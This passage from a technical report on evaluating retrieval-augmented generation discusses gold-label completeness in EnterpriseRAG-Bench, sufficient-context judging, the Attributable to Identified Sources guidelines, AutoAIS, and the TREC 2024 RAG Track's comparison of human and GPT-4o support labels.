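3. If any one judge's labels are consistent with the original gold set, the original labels stand.
4. Otherwise the majority decides. A gold document remains required unless most judges call it invalid, and a new document becomes required only with a strict majority.
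5. If the set of required documents has changed, a model rewrites the gold answer and its facts from the new set. It keeps the anti-hallucination facts, and the pipeline flags the question as corrected.

The third step makes the procedure very conservative. Even if two judges vote to add a document, the original labels stay unchanged if the third judge agrees with them.

The procedure also doesn't fully handle duplicate evidence. The judges may reasonably label a second document with the same answer as valid, since neither document is necessary when the other is present. A system that returns only the second document avoids a penalty for irrelevant material but still has a document recall of 0.

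Sun and colleagues do not report how many labels the procedure changed. Work on older benchmarks suggests that many labels can be missing. Ban, Choi and colleagues (2026) relabelled parts of two widely used search benchmarks in *Completing Missing Annotation* and found 29,824 relevant passages that the original annotators had not marked, compared with 6,976 that they had. EnterpriseRAG-Bench probably has a lower rate of missing labels, because its questions are narrow and the team had already screened them.

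Ban's team had two copies of a language model argue opposite sides of whether a passage was relevant. If the copies still disagreed after two rounds, as they did in 3.5% of cases, the team sent the case to a person. On the rest, the method's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on relevant and on irrelevant passages) was 95.2%. One model judging alone reached 73.9%. A vote among three judges, as in EnterpriseRAG-Bench, should remove some random errors, but it won't remove a bias that all three share.

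### Do revisions favour the systems that take part?

The current leaderboard scores every submission against the gold set from the first release. Label corrections apply only to a later version, so a system can't improve its current score by getting labels changed.

The first release may still favour some systems, because the team dropped any question for which BM25, vector search or the Bash agent found evidence that the gold set lacked. A system that searches differently may find good evidence that none of the three returned, and its recall would be lower as a result.

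Later releases could be more biased because judges will examine documents that participating systems retrieve, while useful documents that only a non-participant would find will stay unlabelled. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (Kochergin and Konovalov, 2026) traces this concern to 1998 research on search evaluation. The bias could affect the leaderboard as well as document recall, since the pipeline rewrites the gold answer when the required documents change.

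The benchmark's mode for comparing two systems avoids part of the problem by pooling the documents from both and scoring both against the same revised labels. A system that returns more documents still has more chances to change the labels.

Possible bias in the labels matters more because Onyx competes on its own benchmark. The leaderboard on Onyx's *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (2026) page ranks the company's system first with 72.4, ahead of OpenClaw with 68.2 and OpenAI File Search with 61.0. Onyx runs or checks the submissions, which guards against false results but not biased labels. There is no evidence that revisions have helped Onyx. A future release could test for this by removing the gold documents that only one system contributed, rescoring every system, and checking whether that system drops. Sun and colleagues do not report such a test.

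### How much of the evidence counts as success?

Even with perfect labels, an evaluator has to decide how to score a retriever that finds only some of the gold evidence. Let S be the set of gold units for a question, such as pages or articles, and R the top k results. In these terms, the two measures from *Controlled Evaluation of Graph and Multimodal Augmentation in RAG*, each averaged over all questions, are:

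Recall@k = 1 if S and R share at least one unit, otherwise 0

all-units completeness = 1 if R contains every unit in S, otherwise 0

For a question with three gold units, they compare with evidence coverage as follows:

| Gold units retrieved | Recall@k | All-units completeness | Evidence coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Recall@k can miss real improvements. The study tested HotpotQA questions that need two articles, where the second is often hard to find from the question alone. Following links between names in a knowledge graph raised all-units completeness from 0.22 to 0.46, and average accuracy across four models rose from 0.485 to 0.655. Recall@k could not rise when the basic retriever had found one of the two articles, because it was already 1.

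The study also compared the accuracy of the basic system's answers when it had retrieved all the gold evidence and when it had not.

| Questions | Accuracy, complete evidence | Accuracy, incomplete evidence |
|---|---|---|
| PubLayNet (scanned scientific pages) | 0.565 | 0 |
| SPIQA (across computer-science papers) | 0.847 | 0.584 |
| HotpotQA, linked articles | 0.977 | 0.346 |
| HotpotQA, comparisons | 0.953 | 0.714 |

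Complete gold evidence can't explain the correct answers in the last column. The model may have learned the answer in training, which is plausible for Wikipedia articles and well-known papers. It may have guessed, especially on comparison questions, which name both possible answers. Or it may have found the answer in a retrieved passage that the annotators never marked, in which case retrieval succeeded and the gold labels were incomplete.

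Judging by the retrieval rates, the two extreme figures come from only three PubLayNet questions and seven HotpotQA comparison questions with incomplete evidence, each answered by four models. The 0.346 is more reliable because it covers 39 questions.

### Judging directly whether the passages suffice

An evaluator can avoid gold labels by judging directly whether the retrieved text is enough to answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines context as sufficient for a question if and only if the question has a plausible answer given the information in that context.

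The evaluator can judge whether a passage is sufficient without knowing the correct answer. For the question "Which country does Ali live in?", the passage "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient because Paris could be in France or Texas. Adding that he took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. A passage can also be sufficient but wrong, since the definition requires only that the answer be plausible.

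Text on the right topic often fails this test. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question asking which laboratory's room 404 gave the "Page Not Found" error its code. A passage explaining what the error means is highly relevant but doesn't name a laboratory.

Joren's team had people label 115 question-context pairs, chosen to be difficult, and used the labels to test automatic raters. The best rater, Gemini 1.5 Pro with instructions and one worked example, agreed with the human label on 93.0% of the pairs, or all but eight. Checking whether the context contained the correct answer, which requires knowing that answer, matched the human label on 80.9%.

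The team then ran the rater on existing benchmarks. In MuSiQue, whose questions come with a fixed set of supporting passages, it labeled 55.4% of the contexts insufficient. Some of these labels are probably wrong, but the figure suggests that supplied evidence may not be enough to answer the question, which is a separate issue from whether it is exhaustive.

Models often answered anyway when the context was insufficient. These are the results for the pairs that people had labelled insufficient:

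| Response | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 9.6% | 23.1% | 9.6% |
| Declined to answer | 50.0% | 61.5% | 53.8% |
| Wrong | 40.4% | 15.4% | 36.5% |

With sufficient context, the same models were correct 82% to 86% of the time. Insufficient context can be worse than none. Rashtchian and Juan report that the smaller model Gemma answered 10.2% of questions incorrectly without context and 66.1% incorrectly with insufficient context.

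All these models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at declining to answer. On EnterpriseRAG-Bench, GPT-5.4 correctly handled all 20 questions whose answers were absent, with each of the three search systems. However, those questions concern an invented company, so the model had learned nothing about it in training that could lead it to answer anyway.

On the standard benchmarks, Joren and colleagues found that models answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time when the context was insufficient. They attribute most of this to knowledge from training, along with lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions and cases where the passages supplied one missing link in a chain of facts. A system that always declined when the context was insufficient would give none of these correct answers. Another option is to search again. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s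 Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a system Google now offers that checks whether the passages suffice and, if they don't, identifies what is missing and searches for it.

A yes-or-no label can't represent partial evidence. Passages that answer two of a question's three parts get the same "insufficient" label as passages that answer none. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) studies this case, in which a good answer covers the supported parts and declines to answer the rest.

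It would take less work to infer sufficiency from existing gold labels, by assuming that a context with no gold document can't answer the question. Kochergin and Konovalov tested this shortcut on 858 questions from multi-turn conversations, using four retrievers. One user asked why glucose meters detect only glucose. A retriever found a passage explaining that the enzyme in the meter reacts only with glucose, but the passage was labeled irrelevant. Under the shortcut, a model would be marked wrong for answering this question correctly and right for declining to answer.

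Such errors became more common as retrieval improved. According to a language-model judge, 28% of the contexts without a gold document still contained the answer with the weakest retriever, and 72% did with the strongest. Better retrievers miss the gold document less often, and when they do miss it, they often find another document that contains the answer. An evaluator using the shortcut would therefore judge refusals least accurately for the best retrievers.

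A lenient judge could produce the same pattern, so Kochergin and Konovalov checked whether a small model, Qwen3-4B, could answer the questions from these contexts. With three of the retrievers, it answered 62% to 67% of the questions correctly when the judge had found the context sufficient, and 23% to 30% when the judge had found it insufficient. Without documents, it answered 1% correctly, though it had been instructed to decline in that case.

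The size of the problem depends on the dataset. In EnterpriseRAG-Bench, many of the unmarked passages came from documents deliberately collected as near misses for the same question. The shortcut did better on MTRAG, a benchmark with human labels and no such documents, but the share of its "insufficient" verdicts that were correct still fell from 72% to 50% as retrieval improved.

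## Attributable to Identified Sources: written guidelines for judging support

Good retrieval doesn't guarantee a supported answer, so an evaluator still has to compare the answer with the passages. Careful readers can disagree about the result. For example, if a document says a subway opened in 1904, some readers will accept the statement that it opened in late 1904 and others won't. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) sets out written rules for these judgements. The team, at Google Research, called its framework Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS) and used "attributable" to mean supported.

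### The "according to" test

A statement s is attributable to a set of source passages P if a generic hearer would, at a chosen level of confidence, affirm this sentence:

According to P, s.

The generic hearer is an idealised reader who knows the language but has no prior information about the speaker. Each project chooses the level of confidence it requires. A statement can pass even if its source is wrong, because the test is only whether the statement is true "according to" that source. A statement fails if the system doesn't supply its source, P, along with it.

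The test works only on a standalone proposition, a declarative sentence that a reader can understand with no context except the time. Rashkin and colleagues illustrate this with an example about the musician George Harrison.

| Sentence | Standalone? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| George Harrison was 25 years old when his album "Wonderwall Music" was released. | Yes | It needs no further context. |
| George Harrison died over 15 years ago. | Yes | The time of the statement fixes its meaning. |
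| He was 25 years old. | No | "He" could be anyone. |
| George Harrison was 25 years old. | No | Nothing indicates when. |

Chat systems often produce sentences whose meaning depends on earlier turns. Suppose a user asks for Harrison's first solo album, learns that it was "Wonderwall Music", and then asks how old he was when it came out. The system answers "he was 25 years old". The reader must work out who "he" is and what time the sentence refers to before judging whether a document supports it.

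The judge therefore evaluates what linguists call the sentence's explicature. This is a paraphrase that a reader can understand without the earlier conversation and that is true in exactly the same circumstances as the original. In this example, the explicature is the first sentence in the table. The bare answer "25 years old" has the same explicature, so the method also covers short answers that aren't full sentences.

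Some responses have no explicature. If the system had answered "the band was The Beatles", nothing in the conversation would show what "the band" referred to, so the response would be uninterpretable. A question such as "Have you heard that album?" has a clear meaning but contains no statement, so the test doesn't apply to it.

### Two questions for the annotators

Annotators don't need to learn this terminology. They answer two yes-or-no questions about each response.

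In the first stage, annotators see the conversation and the response but not the source. They answer the question "Is all of the information relayed by the system response interpretable to you?" If they answer no, they move on to the next item. Hiding the source keeps this judgement strict, because readers tend to forgive a vague response when the source supplies the missing details.

In the second stage, annotators see the source and decide whether all the information in the response is "fully supported by the source document". They first use only the conversation to work out what the response means, then check every part of it against the source. The guidelines suggest putting "according to the document" in front of the response and considering whether the result is accurate. They also recommend applying a journalist's standard by asking whether the writer of the source would accept the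 response as a fair representation. Annotators must ignore whether the source is trustworthy and whether the response answers the user's question.

The guidelines include worked examples:

| Response | What the source states | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The subway first opened in 1904. | It opened in 1904. | Supported |
| The subway first opened in late 1904. | It opened in 1904. | Not supported |
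| Six basketball players have each won an award four times. | Two have won it four times and the other four have won it three times. | Not supported |
| Louis XIV was "a very good person". | He expanded the palace of Versailles. | Not supported |

A single unsupported detail fails the whole response. This keeps the task simple, but an answer with one wrong word gets the same verdict as one that is entirely invented. Later methods avoid this by splitting the answer into claims. The source can also be judged in large units, such as whole documents. *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering* (2025) criticises document-level labels as not useful to people, and instead labels whether each sentence of the source supports the answer.

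Annotators can also flag an item they can't judge, for instance because the text is garbled, the source requires expert knowledge, or the source is too short to show what it is about. Flagged items don't count towards the scores.

The nine full-time annotators worked in Hyderabad, India, and were native speakers of Indian English with no background in linguistics. In a pilot of 50 to 100 items, they wrote a justification for every rating, and the researchers used these to find common errors and revise the instructions. During the main work, the annotators collected difficult cases, which the researchers decided, adding recurring patterns to the guidelines. The average time for a conversational item fell from 375 seconds in the pilot to 73 seconds by the end, partly because annotators no longer had to write justifications. Summaries still took 264 seconds, probably because the source articles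 were much longer.

### How much may a judge infer?

The source for Harrison's age is a short biography that gives his date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the album's release date, November 1968, but not his age. His birthday had passed by November, so he was 25, and Rashkin and colleagues accept the statement as supported. If the biography had given only the two years, he could have been 24 or 25, and the statement would have gone beyond the source.

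Even this case requires some outside knowledge. The biography refers to "his debut solo album", and the reader has to realise that "his" means Harrison's. Rashkin and colleagues point out that this depends on knowing that George is usually a man's name and that musicians release albums.

A second example is harder. The source gives the running times of three films: 178 minutes for the theatrical edition of "The Fellowship of the Ring", 179 for "The Two Towers" and 201 for "The Return of the King". The statement is that the full "Lord of the Rings" trilogy runs for 558 minutes. To accept it, a judge has to do three things:

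1. Add the figures: 178 + 179 + 201 = 558.
2. Know that these three films make up the trilogy, which the source doesn't state.
3. Assume that all three figures are for theatrical editions, although the source specifies this only for the first.

Anyone can check the sum, but the second step depends on what the judge knows, and the third is a guess. A judge who knows that longer editions exist may be less willing to make that guess. Rashkin and colleagues present the example as difficult and don't give a verdict.

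The general instruction in "Attributable to Identified Sources" is to apply the test strictly, with no assumptions beyond what the text conveys. In one example of a table caption, the table lists 87,814 Albanians, 624 Serbs and 361 Roma in the Kosovan municipality of Gjilan. A caption that calls Albanians the largest group counts as supported, because a reader can easily work this out. Another table gives numbers for a candidate in an 1825 Costa Rican election without indicating what they count, so a caption that calls them "seats" does not count as supported.

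These examples suggest that a judge may calculate from or compare facts in the source but may not add facts to it. Under this rule, Harrison's age passes and the trilogy's length fails. The system could support the trilogy's length by also citing a passage that lists the films, since P can contain several passages.

The rule still doesn't settle every case. The Gjilan caption also ranks Serbs second, as does the text accompanying the table. But the same text mentions 978 Turks, more than the 624 Serbs. The guidelines mark the caption as fully supported, though a strict judge could reasonably reject it.

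Names caused many disagreements. One response was about an award to Ann Veneman, but the source called her only "she" and "Veneman". Three of five annotators marked the response as unsupported. Another response named John Mayer as the creator of a charity fund. The source's sentence about the fund called him only "Mayer", although his full name appeared later in the text. The annotators accepted the response, but two of the researchers did not. Rashkin and colleagues had to set explicit rules on when a surname or an unqualified place name is enough. They consider some disagreement unavoidable because people draw on their own knowledge as they read. They suggest that evaluators could separate unanimous verdicts from split ones.

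### The human studies

Rashkin and colleagues tested the guidelines on four datasets: QReCC (questions asked during a conversation), Wizard of Wikipedia (chats about a topic), CNN/DM (news articles with summaries) and ToTTo (tables with captions). They sampled 200 outputs from each model and used the majority judgment of five annotators for each output. For the two conversational datasets, they supplied the correct source text, so the scores reflect how models use evidence, not how well they retrieve it.

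The last column gives the share of interpretable outputs that annotators judged fully supported. T5 and ByT5 are Google language models. Fine-tuning means further training on examples of the task.

| Dataset | System | Interpretable | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| QReCC | Small T5, prompted, with the passage | 43.0% | 82.6% |
| | Small T5, fine-tuned, without the passage | 57.8% | 25.2% |
| | Small T5, fine-tuned, with the passage | 99.0% | 87.9% |
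| | Human-written answers | 99.0% | 87.8% |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | Original baseline | 84.4% | 19.8% |
| | T5 | 98.4% | 39.8% |
| | Dodeca | 100% | 60.1% |
| | T5 trained to keep to the source | 99.5% | 92.4% |
| | Human-written replies | 100% | 15.6% |
| CNN/DM | MatchSum, which copies sentences | 90.0% | 99.4% |
| | Pointer-Gen, which copies in part | 90.0% | 97.8% |
| | BigBird, which writes its own text | 90.0% | 87.2% |
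| | Human-written summaries | 86.0% | 54.1% |
| ToTTo | Five T5 and ByT5 models | 78.9–91.1% | 85.1–88.6% |
| | Human-written captions | 83.9% | 91.0% |

The scores mostly follow the expected pattern. Models that never saw the passage did badly, and summarisers that copied from it did best. A summariser can therefore score well just by quoting, so a high score doesn't show that its summary is useful.

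The support column covers only interpretable answers, so it has to be read together with the interpretability column. On QReCC, the prompted model's support score of 82.6% is close to the fine-tuned model's 87.9%, but most of the prompted model's answers were uninterpretable. Multiplying the two columns shows that 36% of all the prompted model's answers passed both stages, compared with 87% of the fine-tuned model's.

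The references that people wrote were often not fully supported by their sources. The workers who wrote the Wizard of Wikipedia replies were free to add opinions and personal stories. The news summaries came from highlights that journalists had written for readers who already knew some of the background. One highlight placed the football club Blackpool at the bottom of its league, which the article didn't mention. A system trained to imitate such references will learn to add unsupported material, and an evaluator who scores answers by similarity to the references will reward it.

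### How far the annotators agreed

Rashkin and colleagues report Krippendorff's alpha and the share of annotator pairs that agreed. Alpha is interpreted like Cohen's kappa but works with more than two annotators.

| Dataset | Interpretable: pairs agreeing | Interpretable: alpha | Supported: pairs agreeing | Supported: alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QReCC | 96% | 0.91 | 89% | 0.76 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 93% | 0.60 | 88% | 0.79 |
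| CNN/DM | 80% | 0.46 | 89% | 0.69 |
| ToTTo | 95% | 0.84 | 92% | 0.74 |

The team calls this agreement moderate to high, which is fair for the support question. Agreement on interpretability varies more. On Wizard of Wikipedia, alpha is only 0.60 although 93% of pairs agreed, probably because almost every reply was interpretable, which made chance agreement high.

Agreement with experts was lower. Two of the researchers judged 50 items each from QReCC and CNN/DM and settled their differences by discussion. Alpha between the annotators' judgments of support and this expert verdict was 0.54 for QReCC and 0.61 for CNN/DM. Alpha on whether the summaries were interpretable was −0.04, no better than chance. The experts tended to be stricter, and many of the disputed summaries were vaguely worded.

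The nine annotators had trained together and received the same corrections, so some of their agreement may reflect shared habits that aren't in the written guidelines. A new team using the same guidelines might judge support differently. Comparing AIS scores from different teams is therefore risky, though scores from one team can still be used to rank systems.

### Replacing the annotators with an entailment model

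Five judgements at 73 seconds each take about six minutes per answer, or roughly 100 hours for 1,000 answers. In *Attributed Question Answering*, Bohnet, Tran and colleagues (2022) tested a faster method called AutoAIS alongside human ratings. Each system in their study received a question and returned a short answer with one Wikipedia paragraph as its source.

AutoAIS treats the judgement as an entailment problem. An entailment model reads two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates the probability that the first implies the second. Here the premise is the cited paragraph, and the hypothesis combines the question and the answer. Including the question does part of the work of an explicature, since "25 years old" means little without it. The model was a version of T5 with 11 billion parameters, trained on existing collections of entailment examples. The scoring is simple:

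1. The model gives each answer a probability between 0 and 1.
2. A probability of 0.5 or more counts as supported.
3. The system's score is the share of its answers that count as supported.

For the human scores, five trained raters applied the two AIS questions to 1,000 questions, and the majority decided. These are the best systems of each type:

| System | Human AIS | AutoAIS |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieves passages, then answers | 65.5% | 66.3% |
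| Answers from memory, then finds a source | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| The same, with little training data and keyword search | 48.6% | 41.9% |
| Generates an answer and a web address | 46.0% | 41.5% |

Across all the systems, the Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.96, where 1 would mean the scores fell exactly on a straight line. The usual alternative, checking whether the answer matches a reference word for word, had a correlation of 0.45 with human AIS. For example, it marked "Julie Kavner" wrong because the reference was "Julie Deborah Kavner".

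On single answers, Bohnet and colleagues found the correlation "much lower and more variable", though they give no figure. The correlation can be higher for whole systems because errors on single answers cancel out. If AutoAIS wrongly accepts ten of a system's 100 answers and wrongly rejects ten others, the system's score is exactly right even though a fifth of the verdicts are wrong. Bohnet and colleagues therefore recommend AutoAIS for comparing systems during development but advise against relying on its scores for individual answers.

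Even in comparisons between systems, AutoAIS somewhat favored neural search over keyword search, relative to human ratings. In Bohnet and colleagues' detailed results, AutoAIS was 2.3 to 7.0 points below the human score for all six systems that used keyword search and had human ratings. For the ten that used neural search, it ranged from 3.2 points below to 0.8 above. Two systems used the same answers from the same language model and differed only in how they searched for a source. The one with neural search scored 3.3 points higher in human ratings but 8.2 points higher on AutoAIS. A bias of this size is possible even with a correlation of 0.96, and it could mislead a developer choosing between two retrievers.

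A different problem arises when a system uses the metric to choose its own sources. Bohnet and colleagues used AutoAIS to pick the best of 50 retrieved passages. Human scores rose from 65.5% to 71.4% for the system that retrieves first, and from 55.6% to 59.0% for the one that answers from memory. These gains were smaller than the AutoAIS scores predicted, because some of the top-scoring passages had been scored too high. The team published only human scores for these versions and urged others not to evaluate a system with a metric that is part of it.

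### Full, partial and no support

AutoAIS gives a yes-or-no verdict, but a source often supports only part of a sentence. In *A Comparative Analysis of Faithfulness Metrics and Humans in Citation Evaluation*, Zhang, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2024) tested AutoAIS and six other automatic metrics on 12,681 pairs of statements and citations from AI search engines. Human assessors had labelled 6,616 pairs as full support, 1,445 as partial and 4,620 as none. Assessors in the TREC evaluation campaign also use this three-level scale. In one example of partial support, the citation confirmed that Macquarie Island is the most humid place in Australia but not where the island is.

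The researchers measured how well each metric separated two labels at a time, using ROC-AUC, the probability that the metric scores a randomly chosen pair with the better label above one with the worse label. Chance level is 50%. BERTScore, shown for comparison, measures how similar two texts are in meaning.

| Labels compared | AutoAIS | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Full and none | 92.65% | 91.92% |
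| Full and partial | 82.31% | 75.94% |
| Partial and none | 74.21% | 79.89% |

AutoAIS had the best average of the seven metrics, but it did much worse when partial support was involved. Under the AIS guidelines, partial support counts as unsupported, so the second row matters most. In about 18% of comparisons, AutoAIS gave the partially supported statement the higher score. The third row matters less for AIS, since both labels would count as unsupported.

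BERTScore and BARTScore, another similarity measure, both beat AutoAIS at finding the best supporting text among many candidates. Zhang and colleagues suggest that irrelevant text confuses entailment models more than it confuses similarity measures. This result is another reason for caution when using AutoAIS to select sources.

The labels in this test are approximate. Most of the cited web pages were too long for the metrics, so the researchers cut them into chunks of up to 150 words and labelled each chunk by its overlap with the evidence that assessors had extracted. If the evidence for a statement was spread over two chunks, a chunk could be labelled "full support" even though it contained only half the evidence.

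### From entailment models to language-model judges

These entailment results are now mainly of historical interest, because evaluators usually give the passage, the statement and written instructions to a general language model. This change was under way by 2023, when *Evaluating and Modeling Attribution for Cross-Lingual Question Answering* (2023) found that both entailment models and a version of Google's PaLM 2 language model fine-tuned on very little data could detect support accurately. *CryptoAnalystBench* (2026) uses a strong language model to extract claims and check each against the adjacent citations, and calls this approach "industry-standard". In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026), a language model scores each statement 1, 0.5 or 0, depending on whether its cited passages together support it fully, partially or not at all.

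Entailment scores also transferred poorly between datasets. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* found that the best automatic scorer changed with the dataset, and that no scorer in its main audit was reliable on every dataset. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) cites the CiteEval project's argument that yes-or-no entailment is a poor proxy for citation quality, partly because an evaluator should consider everything the system retrieved.

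Written guidelines are still used, now as instructions to the language model that judges support. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) gives several language models a rubric and compares their verdicts with human-reviewed labels on 624 pairs of statements and citations. The source should still be the only evidence, but a language model has already learned in training which films make up the trilogy, and may use that fact even though the source lacks it.

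Language-model judges also disagree with one another about whether a citation supports a claim. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) therefore treats any single verdict as uncertain and uses gold labels to bound the remaining error. But those labels are also uncertain in borderline cases. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) cites a study of 14 benchmarks in which ambiguous human labels substantially changed the ranking of automatic checkers. If annotators would disagree about the 558-minute trilogy, a checker's score on that item depends on which label the benchmark uses.

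## The TREC RAG Track: human and machine judgements of citation support

A language model's judgements of support need to be compared with human judgements, across many systems and answers. Researchers made this comparison in 2024 through TREC, the Text REtrieval Conference, an annual evaluation campaign that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs. TREC consists of tasks called tracks. The organisers of a track give every participating group the same questions and documents, the groups send back their systems' output, and assessors judge it. The assessors are usually NIST contractors with a strong background in analysis, according to NIST's glossary, *TREC Lingo*.

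The RAG Track began in 2024. Its collection held 113.5 million overlapping passages from web pages, and its questions, called topics, came from recent Bing search logs. The organisers chose topics that need a long answer, such as "how taylor swift's age affects her relationships". Each system returned an answer divided into sentences, and each sentence could cite up to 20 passages. *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared human and machine judgements of 45 submissions on 36 topics.

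### Three labels, and only the first citation

The judge reads one answer sentence and one cited passage, then chooses a label:

- **Full support:** the passage supports all of the information in the sentence.
- **Partial support:** the passage supports some of the information but not the rest.
- **No support:** the passage supports none of it.

A sentence with no citation counts as "no support", even if a retrieved passage contains the fact. This is stricter than faithfulness, which gives credit for support from any retrieved passage. But the scheme is more lenient than Attributable to Identified Sources, under which one unsupported detail fails the whole response. Here such a response gets partial support, as does a sentence with one supported detail and five invented ones.

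The assessors judged only the first passage that each sentence cited. A sentence could cite up to 20 passages, typically of 500–1,000 characters each, and the budget was too small for assessors to read them all. The organisers chose to cover more topics rather than judge every citation on a few.

Judging only the first cited passage penalises sentences that draw on several. One sentence in an answer about Taylor Swift said that her 11-year age gap with John Mayer and his reputation as a playboy strained their relationship and left her feeling taken advantage of. It cited three passages. The first mentioned only the age gap and the reputation, so both the assessor and the machine chose partial support. Nobody checked whether the other two passages supported the rest.

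### Weighted precision and recall

The track assigns 1 to a label of full support, 0.5 to partial support and 0 to no support. It then calculates two scores, modelled on the citation precision and recall that Liu and colleagues used for AI search engines.

weighted precision = total support score / number of judged citations

weighted recall = total support score / number of sentences in the answer

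*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, a longer version of the same study, has a worked example with three sentences. The first cites a passage that partially supports it, the second cites a passage that fully supports it, and the third cites nothing.

weighted precision = (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75

weighted recall = (0.5 + 1) / 3 = 0.5

The uncited sentence lowers recall but not precision. If every sentence has a citation, the two scores are the same, because each sentence has exactly one judged citation. "Recall" here does not measure how much of the gold evidence the retriever found.

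The choice of score can reverse the ranking of two systems. ldilab_gpt_4o had a precision of 0.698 and a recall of 0.445, so it must have left many sentences uncited. UDInfolab.RAG.Query scored 0.534 on both. The first is better for a reader who wants reliable citations, and the second for one who wants to check as much of the answer as possible. Some uncited sentences do little harm, though. The Taylor Swift answer opened with an uncited claim that her age had influenced her relationships, which does little more than restate the question.

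Thakur and colleagues also intended precision to penalise unnecessary citations, but it can't when only the first citation is judged. A system could cite 19 irrelevant passages after a good first one without lowering its score.

### How often people and GPT-4o chose the same label

The machine judge was OpenAI's GPT-4o. The team included a version of the "according to" test from Attributable to Identified Sources in the instructions and asked for a label without an explanation. They gave the model one passage at a time, which they had informally found to work better than several at once.

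NIST assessors produced 10,907 labels under two conditions. On 22 topics they worked from scratch, seeing only the sentence and the passage. On the other 14 they also saw GPT-4o's label and could keep or change it, which the team calls post-editing. Post-editing is close to the organisers' original plan, since the track's 2024 guidelines describe support evaluation with help from language models and corrections by NIST assessors.

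These are the results for the 6,742 labels from scratch, as shares of all pairs:

| | GPT-4o: none | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: full | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Assessor: none** | 13.7% | 15.1% | 5.9% | 34.7% |
| **Assessor: partial** | 2.8% | 11.9% | 9.8% | 24.5% |
| **Assessor: full** | 1.5% | 8.9% | 30.4% | 40.8% |
| **Total** | 18.0% | 35.9% | 46.1% | 100% |

The two chose the same label for 56.0% of pairs, the sum of the diagonal. Thakur and colleagues do not give a kappa for this comparison, but their label counts are enough to calculate one here. Chance agreement is 0.347 × 0.180 + 0.245 × 0.359 + 0.408 × 0.461 ≈ 0.339, so:

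kappa = (0.560 − 0.339) / (1 − 0.339) ≈ 0.33

This kappa counts a disagreement between full and partial support as heavily as one between full and none. If neighbouring labels get half credit, in line with the track's own scoring, kappa rises to about 0.43. Both figures are well below the agreement among the annotators who tested Attributable to Identified Sources, although those annotators had only two labels.

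Most of the disagreement involves partial support. When GPT-4o chose "partial support", the assessor agreed only a third of the time and chose "none" 42% of the time. GPT-4o was also more lenient, giving the higher label in 30.8% of all pairs and the lower one in 13.2%. Its support score averaged 0.64 over all the labels, compared with 0.53 for the assessors.

GPT-4o's labels would disappoint a developer who wanted to remove unsupported citations. GPT-4o agreed with only 39% of the assessors' "no support" labels and labelled 17% of those pairs as fully supported. Some of these differences will be the assessors' mistakes. The study does not measure how often two NIST assessors would agree on the same random sample, so it is hard to know how much higher than 0.33 a machine's kappa could reasonably be.

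### What happened when assessors saw the machine's label

Agreement was much higher in the post-editing condition. The kappas in this table are again calculated here from the label counts.

| | From scratch | GPT-4o's label shown |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | 22 | 14 |
| Labels | 6,742 | 4,165 |
| Same label | 56.0% | 72.1% |
| Kappa | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| One judge chose partial, the other full or none | 36.6% | 20.4% |
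| One judge chose full, the other none | 7.4% | 7.6% |

It would be easy to conclude that GPT-4o's labels helped the assessors to judge better. The figures don't show that, for two reasons.

The two conditions had no topics in common, and the 14 topics in the second may have had clearer passages or simpler sentences. GPT-4o's labels were distributed similarly in each condition (46% full support in one and 49% in the other), which is mildly reassuring but doesn't show that the pairs were equally hard to judge.

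Seeing a label may also make an assessor more likely to choose it. Schroeder and colleagues found a large effect of this kind when annotators saw GPT-4's suggestions for themes in conversations. The TREC figures fit this explanation. When GPT-4o chose partial support, assessors working from scratch agreed in 33% of cases, and assessors who could see its label agreed in 59%. Cases where one chose full support and the other chose no support were about as common in both conditions. It looks as if assessors overruled GPT-4o when they thought it plainly wrong and tended to accept its label in borderline cases.

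The higher agreement can't be evidence for GPT-4o's accuracy if GPT-4o's labels helped to produce it. Accepting a suggestion in a borderline case may still be reasonable, and the labels may sometimes have helped assessors notice something they would have missed. A better experiment would give the same pairs to two groups of assessors, show the labels to only one group, and include some deliberately wrong labels to measure how often people accepted them.

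### Re-judging 537 disagreements

Thakur and colleagues then tried to find out whether the assessor's or GPT-4o's label was right when the two differed. They randomly chose 15 pairs with differing labels from each topic, 537 in total, and had an independent person label them from scratch. They also had Meta's Llama 3.1 405B label them, using the same instructions as GPT-4o.

| New judge | Condition | Kappa with GPT-4o | Kappa with NIST assessor |
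|---|---|---|---|
| Independent person | From scratch | 0.29 | −0.03 |
| Independent person | GPT-4o's label shown | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | From scratch | 0.60 | −0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4o's label shown | 0.46 | −0.06 |

On the topics that the original assessor had judged from scratch, the independent person chose GPT-4o's label for 51% of the pairs, chose the assessor's for 31%, and disagreed with both for the remaining 18%.

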